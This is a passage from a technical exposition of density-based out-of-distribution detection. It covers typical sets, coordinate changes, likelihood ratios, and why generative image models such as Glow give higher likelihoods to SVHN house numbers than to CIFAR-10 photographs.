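The first factor rises with $r$, the second falls, and their product peaks at $r = \sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95. Moving from $r = 10$ to $r = 5$ raises the density by a factor of $e^{37.5}$, about $2 \times 10^{16}$. But a ball of radius 5 has only $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, of the volume of a ball of radius 10, and this decrease in volume far outweighs the increase in density.

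With the constant included, $f(5)$ is about $1.7 \times 10^{-14}$. Since $f$ increases between 0 and 5, the probability that a point lies within 5 of the origin is at most $5f(5)$, which is below $10^{-13}$. The actual probability is about $10^{-15}$. Around 99.5 per cent of points lie at distances between 8 and 12 from the origin.

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, give the same example in 784 dimensions, where the shell has a radius of 28. They conclude that even exact densities might not be enough to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

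It is less clear that the origin should be flagged as unusual. *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection* (Abu Zaid, 2022) points out that a small region around the origin is more probable than any region of equal volume in the shell. The shell contains nearly all the data only because it is so large. The origin is also about 10 from a typical observation, while two typical observations are about 14.1 apart. For any feasible sample size, a detector that measured the distance to the nearest training example would therefore rate the origin as more familiar than a new draw from the distribution. However, the origin has length zero, while practically every point anyone will ever observe has a length near 10.

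### The typical set

Information theory has a concept that excludes the origin. Let $H$ be the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution, which is its entropy. For $N$ independent draws, the typical set contains every sequence that satisfies

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i) - H\right| \le \varepsilon$$

By the law of large numbers, the chance that a sequence belongs to this set approaches 1 as $N$ grows, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A detector usually has to classify one input at a time, so researchers set $N = 1$. *SCOPED* (2025), for example, defines a point as OOD if its negative log density is too far above or below $H$.

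The law of large numbers guarantees nothing about a single draw, but the definition still works for the normal distribution because each point consists of 100 independent draws, one per coordinate. For this distribution, $H$ is 141.9 nats, and the negative log density of a random point has a standard deviation of about 7.1 nats. At the origin, the negative log density is 91.9 nats, seven standard deviations below average, so a typicality test flags the origin as unusual, although Bishop's rule rates it the most familiar point. Photographs fit this pattern less well, because the log densities that Guth and colleagues computed for them were spread too widely to form one narrow band.

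Researchers disagree about whether typicality explains why detectors fail in practice. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this explanation and a rival one, that the fitted densities are wrong.

### The same data in other coordinates

If we recorded only each point's distance from the origin, the density would be $f(r)$, and the origin would rank lowest instead of highest. Recording only distances discards information, but the ranking can change even when no information is lost. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) describe each point by its distance and a set of angles, which together identify it exactly. The density in these coordinates is also highest near the shell.

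The reason is the change-of-variables formula. Suppose an invertible function $f$ turns $x$ into $y = f(x)$. A small interval around $x$ contains the same probability before and after, but its width changes by a factor of $|f'(x)|$, so

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

In $d$ dimensions, the divisor is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which $f$ stretches volumes near $x$. Converting minutes to hours changes every width by the same factor, so the points keep the same ranking by density, but a function that stretches some regions more than others can change that ranking.

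For example, suppose calls reach a switchboard at random, one a minute on average. The density of a wait of $x$ minutes is $e^{-x}$, which is 0.905 for a six-second wait and 0.368 for a one-minute wait. If we record the logarithm of the wait instead, the stretching factor is $1/x$ and the density becomes $x e^{-x}$. This is 0.090 for the six-second wait and still 0.368 for the one-minute wait. Taking the logarithm therefore changes the shorter wait from about 2.5 times as dense as the longer one to about a quarter as dense.

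Setting the threshold to flag a fixed share of the data does not remove the problem. If Bishop's rule flags 5 per cent of waits and they are measured in minutes, it flags only those longer than 3 minutes. If they are measured in log minutes, it flags those shorter than about 2.5 seconds or longer than about 4.8 minutes. The false alarm rate is the same, but most of the flagged waits are different.

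Physicists searching for new particles face this choice of coordinates in practice. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) fitted a neural density model to the masses of the two main jets (sprays of particles) in simulated collisions. They then did the same with the logarithms of the masses, since taking logarithms is a routine step in preparing such data. Only about 20 per cent of the events in the least dense 1 per cent were the same in both versions.

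The choice of coordinates matters less when the density varies by much more than the stretching factor. The longest eruption in Silverman's table is about three times as long as the shortest, so switching to log minutes changes the ratio of the densities at any two eruptions in the table by at most that factor. The gap between short and long eruptions remains a low-density region, since the density around 4.25 minutes is about seven times that in the gap in minutes and about 11 times in log minutes.

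Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, defend defining anomalies by low density, partly because this definition identifies points in the gaps between clusters. In one simulation, they drew 990 points from two well-separated bell curves and added ten points between them. Their density-based methods detected 87 to 96 per cent of the added points on average, while a rule based on distance from the median detected none.

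The stretching factors multiply across thousands of coordinates. Image files usually store brightness as roughly the light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2, and converting back to intensity loses no information. If one tiny colour image has all 3,072 stored values at 20 per cent of the maximum and another has them all at 80 per cent, the conversion multiplies the density of the dark image relative to the bright one by $4^{1.2 \times 3072}$, or about $10^{2219}$.

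### A map that makes every point equally dense

Le Lan and Dinh showed that a change of coordinates can remove the differences in density between points. In one dimension, for example, replacing each value with the share of the distribution below it gives new values that are uniform between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere.

In $d$ dimensions, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does the same thing one coordinate at a time. It replaces the first coordinate by its rank in the distribution, the second by its rank among points with the same first coordinate, and so on. The map stretches volume by the product of the conditional densities, which equals $p(x)$ by the chain rule, so the new density is $p(x)/p(x) = 1$. The map is invertible, so the data keep all their information, but no density threshold can separate any two points. A typicality test also fails, because the negative log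 density is zero everywhere and so is the entropy, which makes every point exactly typical. The origin of the 100-dimensional bell curve becomes the centre of a cube, where it is no denser or more typical than any other point.

Other maps can produce almost any ranking. Suppose $s(x)$ is a continuous score that never falls below some positive number. If we stretch the last coordinate by a factor of $p(x)/s(x)$ at each point, the new density there is $s(x)$. Someone who knows the original density could therefore make a chosen group of ordinary points look like the outliers.

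Requiring the new coordinates to follow a standard distribution such as the normal, as many generative models do, does not help. Le Lan and Dinh proved that in two or more dimensions, for any two points, some continuous invertible map leaves the distribution unchanged but exchanges the two points' densities. The map first makes the data uniform, then rotates a small region so that the two points swap places, and finally undoes the first step. The rotation fades to nothing at the region's edge.

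They also built an example from ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels in an image were shades of black, about one in 1,000 was white, and about one in 10,000 was a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the black pixels were spread over 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so both had the same density. Both a density threshold and a typicality test would flag only the dark grey, which is hard to tell from black by eye.

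### Whether the verdict should depend on coordinates

From these results, Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector's decisions "should be invariant to any continuous invertible reparametrization". They draw an analogy with classification, where a photograph of a cat has the same label whether the file stores pixel values or a compressed code, because the label describes the animal. If being anomalous is likewise a property of the thing observed, changing the file format should not alter it. They accept that a good representation helps a model learn from limited data, but they expect its influence to disappear as the data grow.

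Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that the training density is positive everywhere. If unfamiliar inputs fall only where that density is exactly zero, an exact density would separate them perfectly from the training data, even after a change of coordinates, because a smooth change with a smooth inverse keeps a zero density at zero. Images of house numbers and photographs of animals might be separate in this way. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight normally distributed noise makes both densities positive at every point in pixel space, and that nobody knows whether anomalies in general lie where the training density is zero.

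A more basic objection is that the coordinates may contain information a detector needs. According to Abu Zaid, reviewers at a machine-learning conference rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with the principle, and he came to agree with them. He imagines scientists studying particles whose states lie between 0 and 1. They know that the density of states is uniform except in one of 100 equal intervals, where it is half as high, and they want to find that interval. Their instrument can only report which of two particles has the higher state. Comparing each particle with many others gives its rank, but ranks are uniformly distributed wherever the low-density interval lies, so no amount of this data can help them find it.

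A detector that satisfies the principle must classify the true states the same way as the ranks. It therefore cannot take the thin interval into account, even when the scientists can measure states directly. Abu Zaid shows that for any such detector that learns only from ordinary data, the part of the uniform cube it flags must be fixed before it receives any data. In at least one of the 100 possible cases, at most 2 per cent of the flagged region lies in the thin interval.

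This is a good argument against requiring detectors trained on ordinary data alone to satisfy the principle. It does not justify the practice that Le Lan and Dinh criticise, because it works only if the original coordinates are meaningful. The scientists had a reason to care about density per unit of state, but engineers who apply Bishop's rule to pixel values rarely have a comparable reason, because those values depend on lenses, sensors and file formats designed for other purposes.

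*Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020) suggests a weaker requirement, that the density should respect only the symmetries known to hold for the problem. For instance, rotating a whole molecule should not change how anomalous it looks. This requirement uses knowledge about molecules, but many coordinate systems satisfy it and still rank molecules differently.

Another remedy is to specify how to measure volume. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that, for distributions over a network's weights, density comparisons stay the same when the coordinates change, if we convert the measure of volume along with the density. Bishop's rule measures volume in whatever coordinates the data arrive in. If we replace that measure with a second probability distribution, the density compares how well the two distributions explain the input.

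### Comparing two distributions

Let $q(x)$ be the density of the inputs we want to catch, which the training distribution $p(x)$ did not produce. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels, so the ratio stays the same at every point.

The ratio is also the best possible score. Suppose we accept false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary inputs and want to catch as many foreign ones as possible. Flagging a small region around $x$ adds false alarms in proportion to $p(x)$ and catches foreign inputs in proportion to $q(x)$. We should therefore flag the regions with the highest $q(x)/p(x)$ first and stop when the false alarm rate reaches 5 per cent. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and because it holds at every false alarm rate, no other score has a higher AUROC.

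Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reach the same ranking through Bayes' theorem. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs comes from $q$, the probability that a given input does is

$$P(\text{other} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\,\Lambda(x)}}$$

which rises with $\Lambda$. The geyser example shows how this works. Suppose a second geyser's eruptions are spread evenly between 4 and 4.5 minutes, so that $q$ is 2 per minute there, while Old Faithful's density is 0.54. The ratio is 3.7 inside the interval and zero outside it. Even this best possible score has an AUROC of only about 0.86, because 27 per cent of Old Faithful's eruptions fall in the same interval. If the second geyser produces one eruption in 1,000, an eruption of 4.2 minutes has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being one of them.

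Zhang and Wischik use a narrow bell curve to show how density alone can mislead. In 100 dimensions, let the training distribution be standard normal and let foreign inputs have half its standard deviation in every coordinate. Foreign points then lie about 5 from the origin, where the training density is $e^{37.5}$ times its value at an ordinary point. Bishop's rule would rate nearly every foreign input as more familiar than nearly every ordinary one. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

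$$\log\Lambda(x) = 100\log 2 - 1.5\,r^2$$

which is about $+32$ at a typical foreign point and $-81$ at a typical ordinary one, so the ratio separates them almost perfectly.

If foreign inputs instead have twice the training distribution's standard deviation, the ratio rises with distance from the origin, and a density threshold works as well as the ratio. A point at a distance of 5 has the same density under $p$ in both cases, but it is strong evidence of a foreign source in the first and strong evidence against one in the second. Zhang and Wischik conclude that low density is a reasonable test for outliers, but that deciding whether an input came from another distribution requires comparing two densities.

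Computing the ratio requires specifying $q$. Choi and colleagues call this requirement a severe flaw in detectors trained to separate ordinary data from known anomalies, because anomalies may be rare or an adversary may design new ones. A density threshold appears to avoid this problem because it uses only the training distribution.

### The uniform alternative

A density threshold does not in fact avoid the need for an alternative. As Zhang and Wischik recount, Bishop had already treated novelty detection as a choice between two distributions and taken the unknown one to be constant. If $q(x) = c$ throughout the region of possible inputs, then

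$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{c}{p(x)}$$

and flagging high ratios is the same as flagging low densities. Bishop's rule is thus a likelihood-ratio test against a uniform alternative. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that the density has the best possible AUROC under this assumption. The uniform distribution is not the only alternative for which this holds, as the wider bell curve shows. The exact condition is that the ratio must fall whenever the training density rises.

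The two rules for waiting times disagreed because a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another. Thresholding the density of minutes amounts to assuming that a foreign wait is equally likely to fall in any minute of the possible range. Thresholding the density of log minutes amounts to assuming that it is as likely to last between 0.6 and 6 seconds as between 1 and 10 minutes, which makes very short waits suspicious.

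The uniform alternative also explains why Bishop's rule accepts the origin of the 100-dimensional bell curve. Suppose foreign inputs are uniform in a ball of radius 20. The fraction of them within 5 of the origin is $4^{-100}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. The fraction for the training distribution is $10^{-15}$, which is about $10^{45}$ times as large. Inputs in that region are extremely rare under both distributions, but much rarer under the uniform one.

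For images, a uniform distribution over pixel values produces static, like an untuned analogue television. Thresholding the density over pixel values is therefore the ideal way to tell photographs from static. With Guth and colleagues' network, such a threshold would catch pure noise but accept a plain grey image. The argument for thresholding doesn't imply that it should catch plain images or photographs of unfamiliar objects.

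Järve and colleagues conjecture that it is always possible to find coordinates in which foreign inputs are uniform. For a single known alternative density $q$ that is positive throughout a convex region containing the data, the Knothe–Rosenblatt map provides such coordinates when we apply it to $q$ instead of $p$. The stretching factor is then $q(x)$, and the training density in the new coordinates is $p(x)/q(x)$. Thresholding that density is exactly the likelihood-ratio test. So coordinates can encode the prior knowledge a detector needs, as claimed in the reply to Le Lan and Dinh, and that knowledge is an assumption about which foreign inputs to expect.

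In practice, $q$ is unknown, so engineers must substitute something for it. Abu Zaid lists the usual assumptions, which are that anomalies are rare, overlap little with ordinary data and are not concentrated in one place. Zhang and Wischik discuss more specific substitutes, such as a large collection of general images or a distribution that assigns more probability to images a standard compressor can shrink. They don't settle how well any one substitute works across many kinds of unfamiliar input.

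## What happens when learned densities are used as detectors

By 2018, neural networks modelled small photographs well enough for researchers to try Bishop's rule on them, and it failed in a way few had expected. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained networks on one collection of images and found that they often gave higher densities to images from a completely different collection than to images from the original one. Choi and colleagues independently reported the same reversal. Researchers in this field call the density a fitted model gives an input the input's likelihood.

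### House numbers score higher than photographs

The main network in the study was Glow, which is a flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of equally many numbers, and training pushes those numbers towards a standard normal distribution. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|$$

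The first term is the log density of the transformed image under the normal distribution, and the second is the log of the stretching factor.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN (Street View House Numbers), whose images are the same size. They trained another on FashionMNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Scores are in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/d$, so a lower score means a higher density.

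| Training images | Test images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The network trained on photographs gave images of house numbers a log density 1.075 bits per dimension higher than it gave new photographs. Over 3,072 dimensions, that makes the density about $10^{994}$ times higher. The whole distribution of log densities had shifted, so the difference was not caused by a few odd images.

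Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for conditions under which the reversal would disappear. It also occurred with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow networks made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers scored higher throughout. A network trained on celebrity faces (the CelebA collection) also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces, and one trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers and, by a smaller margin, to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet images. A network trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to photographs than to house numbers. Images of a single flat colour had the highest densities of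 all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 network.

The reversal is common but not universal. When Morningstar and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on FashionMNIST, a plain density threshold separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.931.

### The same weakness in bacterial DNA

Image collections like these are convenient for testing, but telling frogs from house numbers has no practical use. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more realistic test. Doctors would like to identify the bacteria in a patient's blood from fragments of DNA, but by one estimate 60 to 80 per cent of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet described. A classifier trained on known bacteria will assign many of these sequences to a known class, and may do so confidently.

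Ren and colleagues tested whether a learned density could detect unfamiliar bacteria, using date of discovery to separate familiar classes from unfamiliar ones. Ten classes discovered before 2011 are in-distribution. Another 60, discovered between 2011 and 2016, are for tuning the detector, and 60 discovered later are for the final test. Each input is a DNA fragment of 250 letters, each A, C, G or T. They trained a network to predict each letter from those before it, then multiplied these probabilities to get the fragment's likelihood. Flagging fragments with low likelihood as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.626, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

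The likelihood of a DNA sequence depended heavily on the share of its letters that are G or C. That share ranges from 16.5 to 75 per cent across bacteria and tends to be similar within related groups, so a new species can score well just by having the right mix of letters. Similarly, when Ren and colleagues trained a network on images of clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of its pixels that were pure black. Digits can therefore score well because they have more black background than clothes do.

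### Contrast and simplicity

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to low contrast. In their first Glow network, the normal-density term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the stretching term outweighed it and made their overall score higher. They therefore built a version of Glow that stretches volume equally everywhere. House numbers still scored higher in this simpler network, which can be analysed.

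Suppose the training distribution $p^*$ and a foreign distribution $q$ have the same average image. Expanding the network's log density to second order around that image gives

$$E_q[\log p] - E_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i\left(\sigma^2_{q,i} - \sigma^2_{p^*,i}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{q,i}$ and $\sigma^2_{p^*,i}$ are the variances of the $i$-th pixel value and $c_i$ is the second derivative of $\log p$ in that direction. For the equal-stretching network every $c_i$ is negative (or, in a degenerate case, zero), whatever weights the network has learned. The data with the smaller variance therefore get the higher density. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the three colour channels were 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, against 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as a narrow bell curve can sit inside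 a wide one. As this account predicts, moving every pixel value towards middle grey raised the likelihood of both sets. They call the approximation crude, and the guarantee about the sign holds only for the simplified network.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, proposed a broader explanation, that simple images receive high likelihoods. They measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression, using formats such as PNG. Across 12 image datasets, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and about −0.77 for networks trained on FashionMNIST.

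One experiment varied complexity directly by taking images of random noise, replacing each block of pixels with its average, and enlarging the blocks step by step until the whole image was one colour. The likelihood rose at every step, but the experiment does not separate simplicity from low contrast. Averaging a block of $k$ by $k$ independent pixels also divides their standard deviation by $k$, so by the last step the images are all nearly the same middle grey.

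Serrà and colleagues suggest that compressed size could almost replace the likelihood as a detector. The two perform similarly on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.077 for size and 0.083 for a Glow network's likelihood, but they differ more on traffic signs, with 0.356 for size and 0.609 for likelihood. Traffic signs usually compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs but usually get lower densities, so the network must have learned something about photographs that a general compressor does not capture. Simplicity accounts for most of the variation in likelihood, but it does not explain why a network trained only on photographs gives any appreciable density to house numbers.

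### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give the link between simplicity and likelihood an exact form. If inputs come from a distribution $q$ and the fitted model is $p_\theta$, then

$$E_q[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) - H(q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much using the wrong model lowers the average log-likelihood, and the entropy $H(q)$ measures how spread out the inputs are. Foreign inputs have a larger divergence than familiar ones but can still have a higher average log-likelihood if their entropy is low enough.

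The two bell curves in 100 dimensions illustrate this. Under a perfect model of the wider curve, points from the narrower one incur a penalty of 31.8 nats, but their entropy is 69.3 nats lower than that of ordinary points, so they score 37.5 nats higher on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show that when the gap between average scores is large compared with the spread of scores, most individual foreign inputs outscore ordinary ones. In this example, their bound guarantees that a foreign point outscores an ordinary one at least 96 per cent of the time.

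Nobody knows the entropies of real image distributions, but the Glow scores allow a rough version of the same calculation. The network trained on photographs scores 3.464 bits per dimension on its own kind of image, and the one trained on house numbers scores 2.057 on its own kind, a difference of 1.407. Scoring house numbers with the photograph network instead adds only 0.332. The difference in difficulty between the two collections is thus about four times the increase from using the wrong network, and subtracting that increase from the difference gives the observed gap of 1.075.

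The formula is an identity, however, and holds for good and bad models alike. Low entropy explains why a modest penalty is too small to make house numbers look strange, but not why the penalty is modest. If house numbers were impossible under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density and the penalty would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that the finite scores suggest poor model fit is part of the problem.

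### High density with almost no probability

A network trained on photographs never seems to generate house numbers, even though it gives them higher densities than photographs. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that the volume around a low-dimensional set of images can be so small that even a very high density there gives almost no probability.

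They illustrate this with a model in three dimensions that mixes two bell curves far apart. The familiar one is a flat disc, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The foreign one is a needle, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The needle has a small weight $\delta$. At their centres, the ratio of the needle's density to the disc's is about

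$$\delta \times \frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the centre of the needle is ten times as dense as the centre of the disc, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. Each further direction in which the foreign data are thin multiplies the density ratio by 10,000. With thousands of pixels, $\delta$ can therefore be so small that nobody will ever see a foreign sample, while the needle's centre remains denser.

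This picture also explains why the network gives foreign images higher density than training images only when the foreign images are simpler. Simpler images fill fewer dimensions, so they can have high density and still have negligible total probability. If the foreign images filled more dimensions than the training images, high density over them would amount to a large probability, and the network would generate them.

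To explain why the model's density is high where a different collection of images lies, Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier findings that convolutional flows mainly capture fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels. Many kinds of image share these regularities, so raising the density of photographs also raises the density of house numbers. They suspect that other kinds of network behave similarly.

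### Errors where a model has no data

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the fitted model. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples, so the true density of house numbers under that distribution is presumably zero. On this view, Bishop's rule would work if the model matched the true distribution. They acknowledge that the assumption of separate supports is untestable.

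The obvious objection is that these networks are good models by the usual measures. They generate convincing images and predict held-out ones well. Zhang and colleagues reply that neither measure is sensitive to the errors that matter here, and a small calculation shows why. Let $p$ be a perfect model of the training distribution and $q$ a distribution of foreign images. Contaminate the perfect model with 1 per cent of the foreign one:

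$$m(x) = 0.99\,p(x) + 0.01\,q(x)$$

For every familiar image, $m(x)$ is at least $0.99\,p(x)$, so the average log likelihood on held-out data falls by at most $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats per image. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is less than 0.000005 bits per dimension, and researchers usually report only two or three decimal places. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network five times on FashionMNIST from different random starting points, its average log likelihood varied with a standard deviation of 6 nats, about 600 times the 0.01-nat drop.

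Where $p$ is zero, the contamination raises the density of foreign images from zero to $0.01\,q(x)$, which is only 4.6 nats below their density under a perfect model of the foreign images. If $q$ is concentrated, that is very high. The two Glow networks' scores on their own data can stand in for $p$ and $q$. House numbers are then about 4,322 bits denser than photographs under their respective models, and the 1 per cent weight reduces that gap by fewer than seven bits. Even a weight of $10^{-1300}$ would leave house numbers denser. A model with that weight would have to generate around $10^{1300}$ images before producing one house number, and its test score would be indistinguishable from a perfect one.

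Zhang and colleagues give a discrete version. Suppose the familiar distribution is uniform over a million images and there are 10,000 foreign ones. Moving 1 per cent of the probability to the foreign images makes each of them slightly more probable than a familiar image. With only 100 foreign images, moving 0.01 per cent is enough. The smaller the foreign set, the smaller the error needed to make its images more probable than familiar ones. This fits the observation that simple images cause the trouble, because there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

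They also showed that a network's design is not always the cause of the failure. The likelihood from PixelCNN++, an autoregressive network, separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.097. They retrained the network to give high likelihoods to clothing and low ones to digits. The AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. This kind of network can therefore represent a density that fits clothing well and excludes digits, but ordinary training does not find it. One likely reason is that maximum-likelihood training heavily penalizes a model for giving too little density to images that occur, but hardly penalizes it for placing a little probability elsewhere. Because the retraining used digits, the result doesn't show whether the network would detect other unfamiliar images.

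### Whether the models or the rule is at fault

The rival view is that the rule is wrong, because images of house numbers really do have high density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10. They lie outside its typical set, on this view, so they almost never appear in samples from it. Zhang and colleagues raise three objections to this view, some stronger than others.

First, no detector can perfectly separate two distributions that overlap, and they find it implausible that photographs and house numbers are inseparable in principle. But overlap can be harmless. The two bell curves in 100 dimensions both have positive density everywhere, yet the likelihood ratio separates them almost without error.

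Their second objection is that when distributions overlap, a wrong model can detect better than the right one. They demonstrated this by treating a published Glow network, whose exact density is available, as the truth and briefly training a smaller network on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller network was clearly worse as a density model, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for Glow, but it was better at recognising celebrity faces as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. Improving a density model therefore does not always improve detection. This is possible because the best score for detecting a known alternative is the likelihood ratio, and a wrong density may happen to be closer to that ratio than the true density is.

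The third objection is the strongest. Among long strings of independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 75 per cent, the string of all ones is the most probable, but it is outside the typical set, whose members have close to 75 per cent ones. Replacing one typical string with the string of all ones gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set therefore cannot be the right boundary just because it is small and contains nearly all the probability, and its definition gives no other reason to call the string of all ones foreign.

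Kamkari and colleagues agree that photographs and house numbers almost certainly do not overlap, but they dispute that poor fit causes the failure. Their evidence comes from images the networks generated. A network's density is exactly right for its own samples, yet a flow trained on FashionMNIST still gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to the clothes it had generated. This shows that Bishop's rule can fail even for a density known perfectly, but not that the true distribution of clothing images has the same high density over digits, which Zhang and colleagues deny. Kamkari and colleagues themselves accept that the model may differ from the true distribution on a set of very small volume. Both accounts describe a tiny amount of misplaced probability in a tiny volume, and they differ mainly over whether to call that a bad fit.

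Collecting more photographs or training a network to a better test score barely constrains the part of the density that a detector relies on.

### No score works against every alternative

A different score might do better than the density, but Zhang and colleagues prove that any detector that reduces an input to a single number does no better than guessing against some foreign distributions, even when the training distribution is known exactly. The only condition is that different inputs share the same score over some range of scores that actually occurs.

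The proof constructs a distribution of foreign inputs whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the familiar inputs. For each score, it makes some of the familiar inputs with that score more common and others rarer, while keeping the overall probability of the score the same. At any threshold, the detector therefore flags the same share of foreign inputs as of familiar ones, and the AUROC is 0.5.

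Their example uses a standard normal distribution in the plane, with the exact density as the score. The density depends only on the distance from the centre, so it stays the same if each point is moved, at the same distance, onto the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. Anyone who plotted a dozen of the moved points would see the change, and checking whether the coordinates are equal would identify every one of them. But a density threshold cannot do better than chance, and a typicality test fails too because it is also a function of the density.

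The theorem implies that each detector has its own blind spots, not that some distribution defeats every detector. A claim that one score is better than another is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which foreign inputs matter. Even the likelihood ratio performs less well against alternatives it was not designed for. Proposed repairs are best judged by which foreign inputs each one makes easier to detect and which it makes harder.

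### Flagging scores that are unusual in either direction

The simplest fix is to flag densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) took a batch of $M$ inputs and measured how far its average log density was from the training set's average. They set the threshold for flagging a batch by measuring the same distance for many batches of $M$ inputs drawn from held-out data.

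With a Glow network trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the test flagged 42 per cent of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. Larger batches help because averaging $M$ scores divides the random variation by $\sqrt{M}$. But the calculation assumes that the whole batch comes from one source, and an operator who has to accept or reject inputs one at a time doesn't have such a batch.

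Even large batches don't help if the average scores coincide. The test flagged only about 20 per cent of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of 100 categories in the same style as CIFAR-10. For a network trained on celebrity faces, the log densities of faces and of CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at nearly the same value, so no threshold could separate them reliably.

The density-of-states method of Morningstar and colleagues uses the fact that a flow's log density is the sum of a normal-density term and a stretching term. Photographs may get the same total as faces from a different combination of the two. The method records both terms and their total for every training image, fits a separate one-dimensional kernel density estimate to each of the three, and flags an input whose values are rare. This avoids the curse of dimensionality because the network has already reduced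 3,072 numbers to three, but the method misses any difference that those three numbers do not reflect.

Morningstar and colleagues compared several repairs on the same Glow networks, one input at a time. The table shows a selection of the AUROCs.

| Training images | Foreign images | Density | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.064 | 0.973 |
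| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.914 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.533 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.819 | 0.988 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.323 | 0.861 |

Typicality detects the house numbers that the plain density misses, but it does worse than the plain density when unfamiliar images have low densities, because some of its false alarms go to familiar images with high densities. Density of states is the most consistent of the four methods, but it also separated CelebA faces from their mirror images with an AUROC of 0.945. Few people would call a mirrored face unfamiliar, so an unusual score may reflect a trivial difference.

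Zhang and colleagues argue that the success of these methods is not evidence for the typical-set view. If a model mistakenly gives some foreign images very high densities, a detector that flags unusually high densities will catch them whatever the cause of the mistake.

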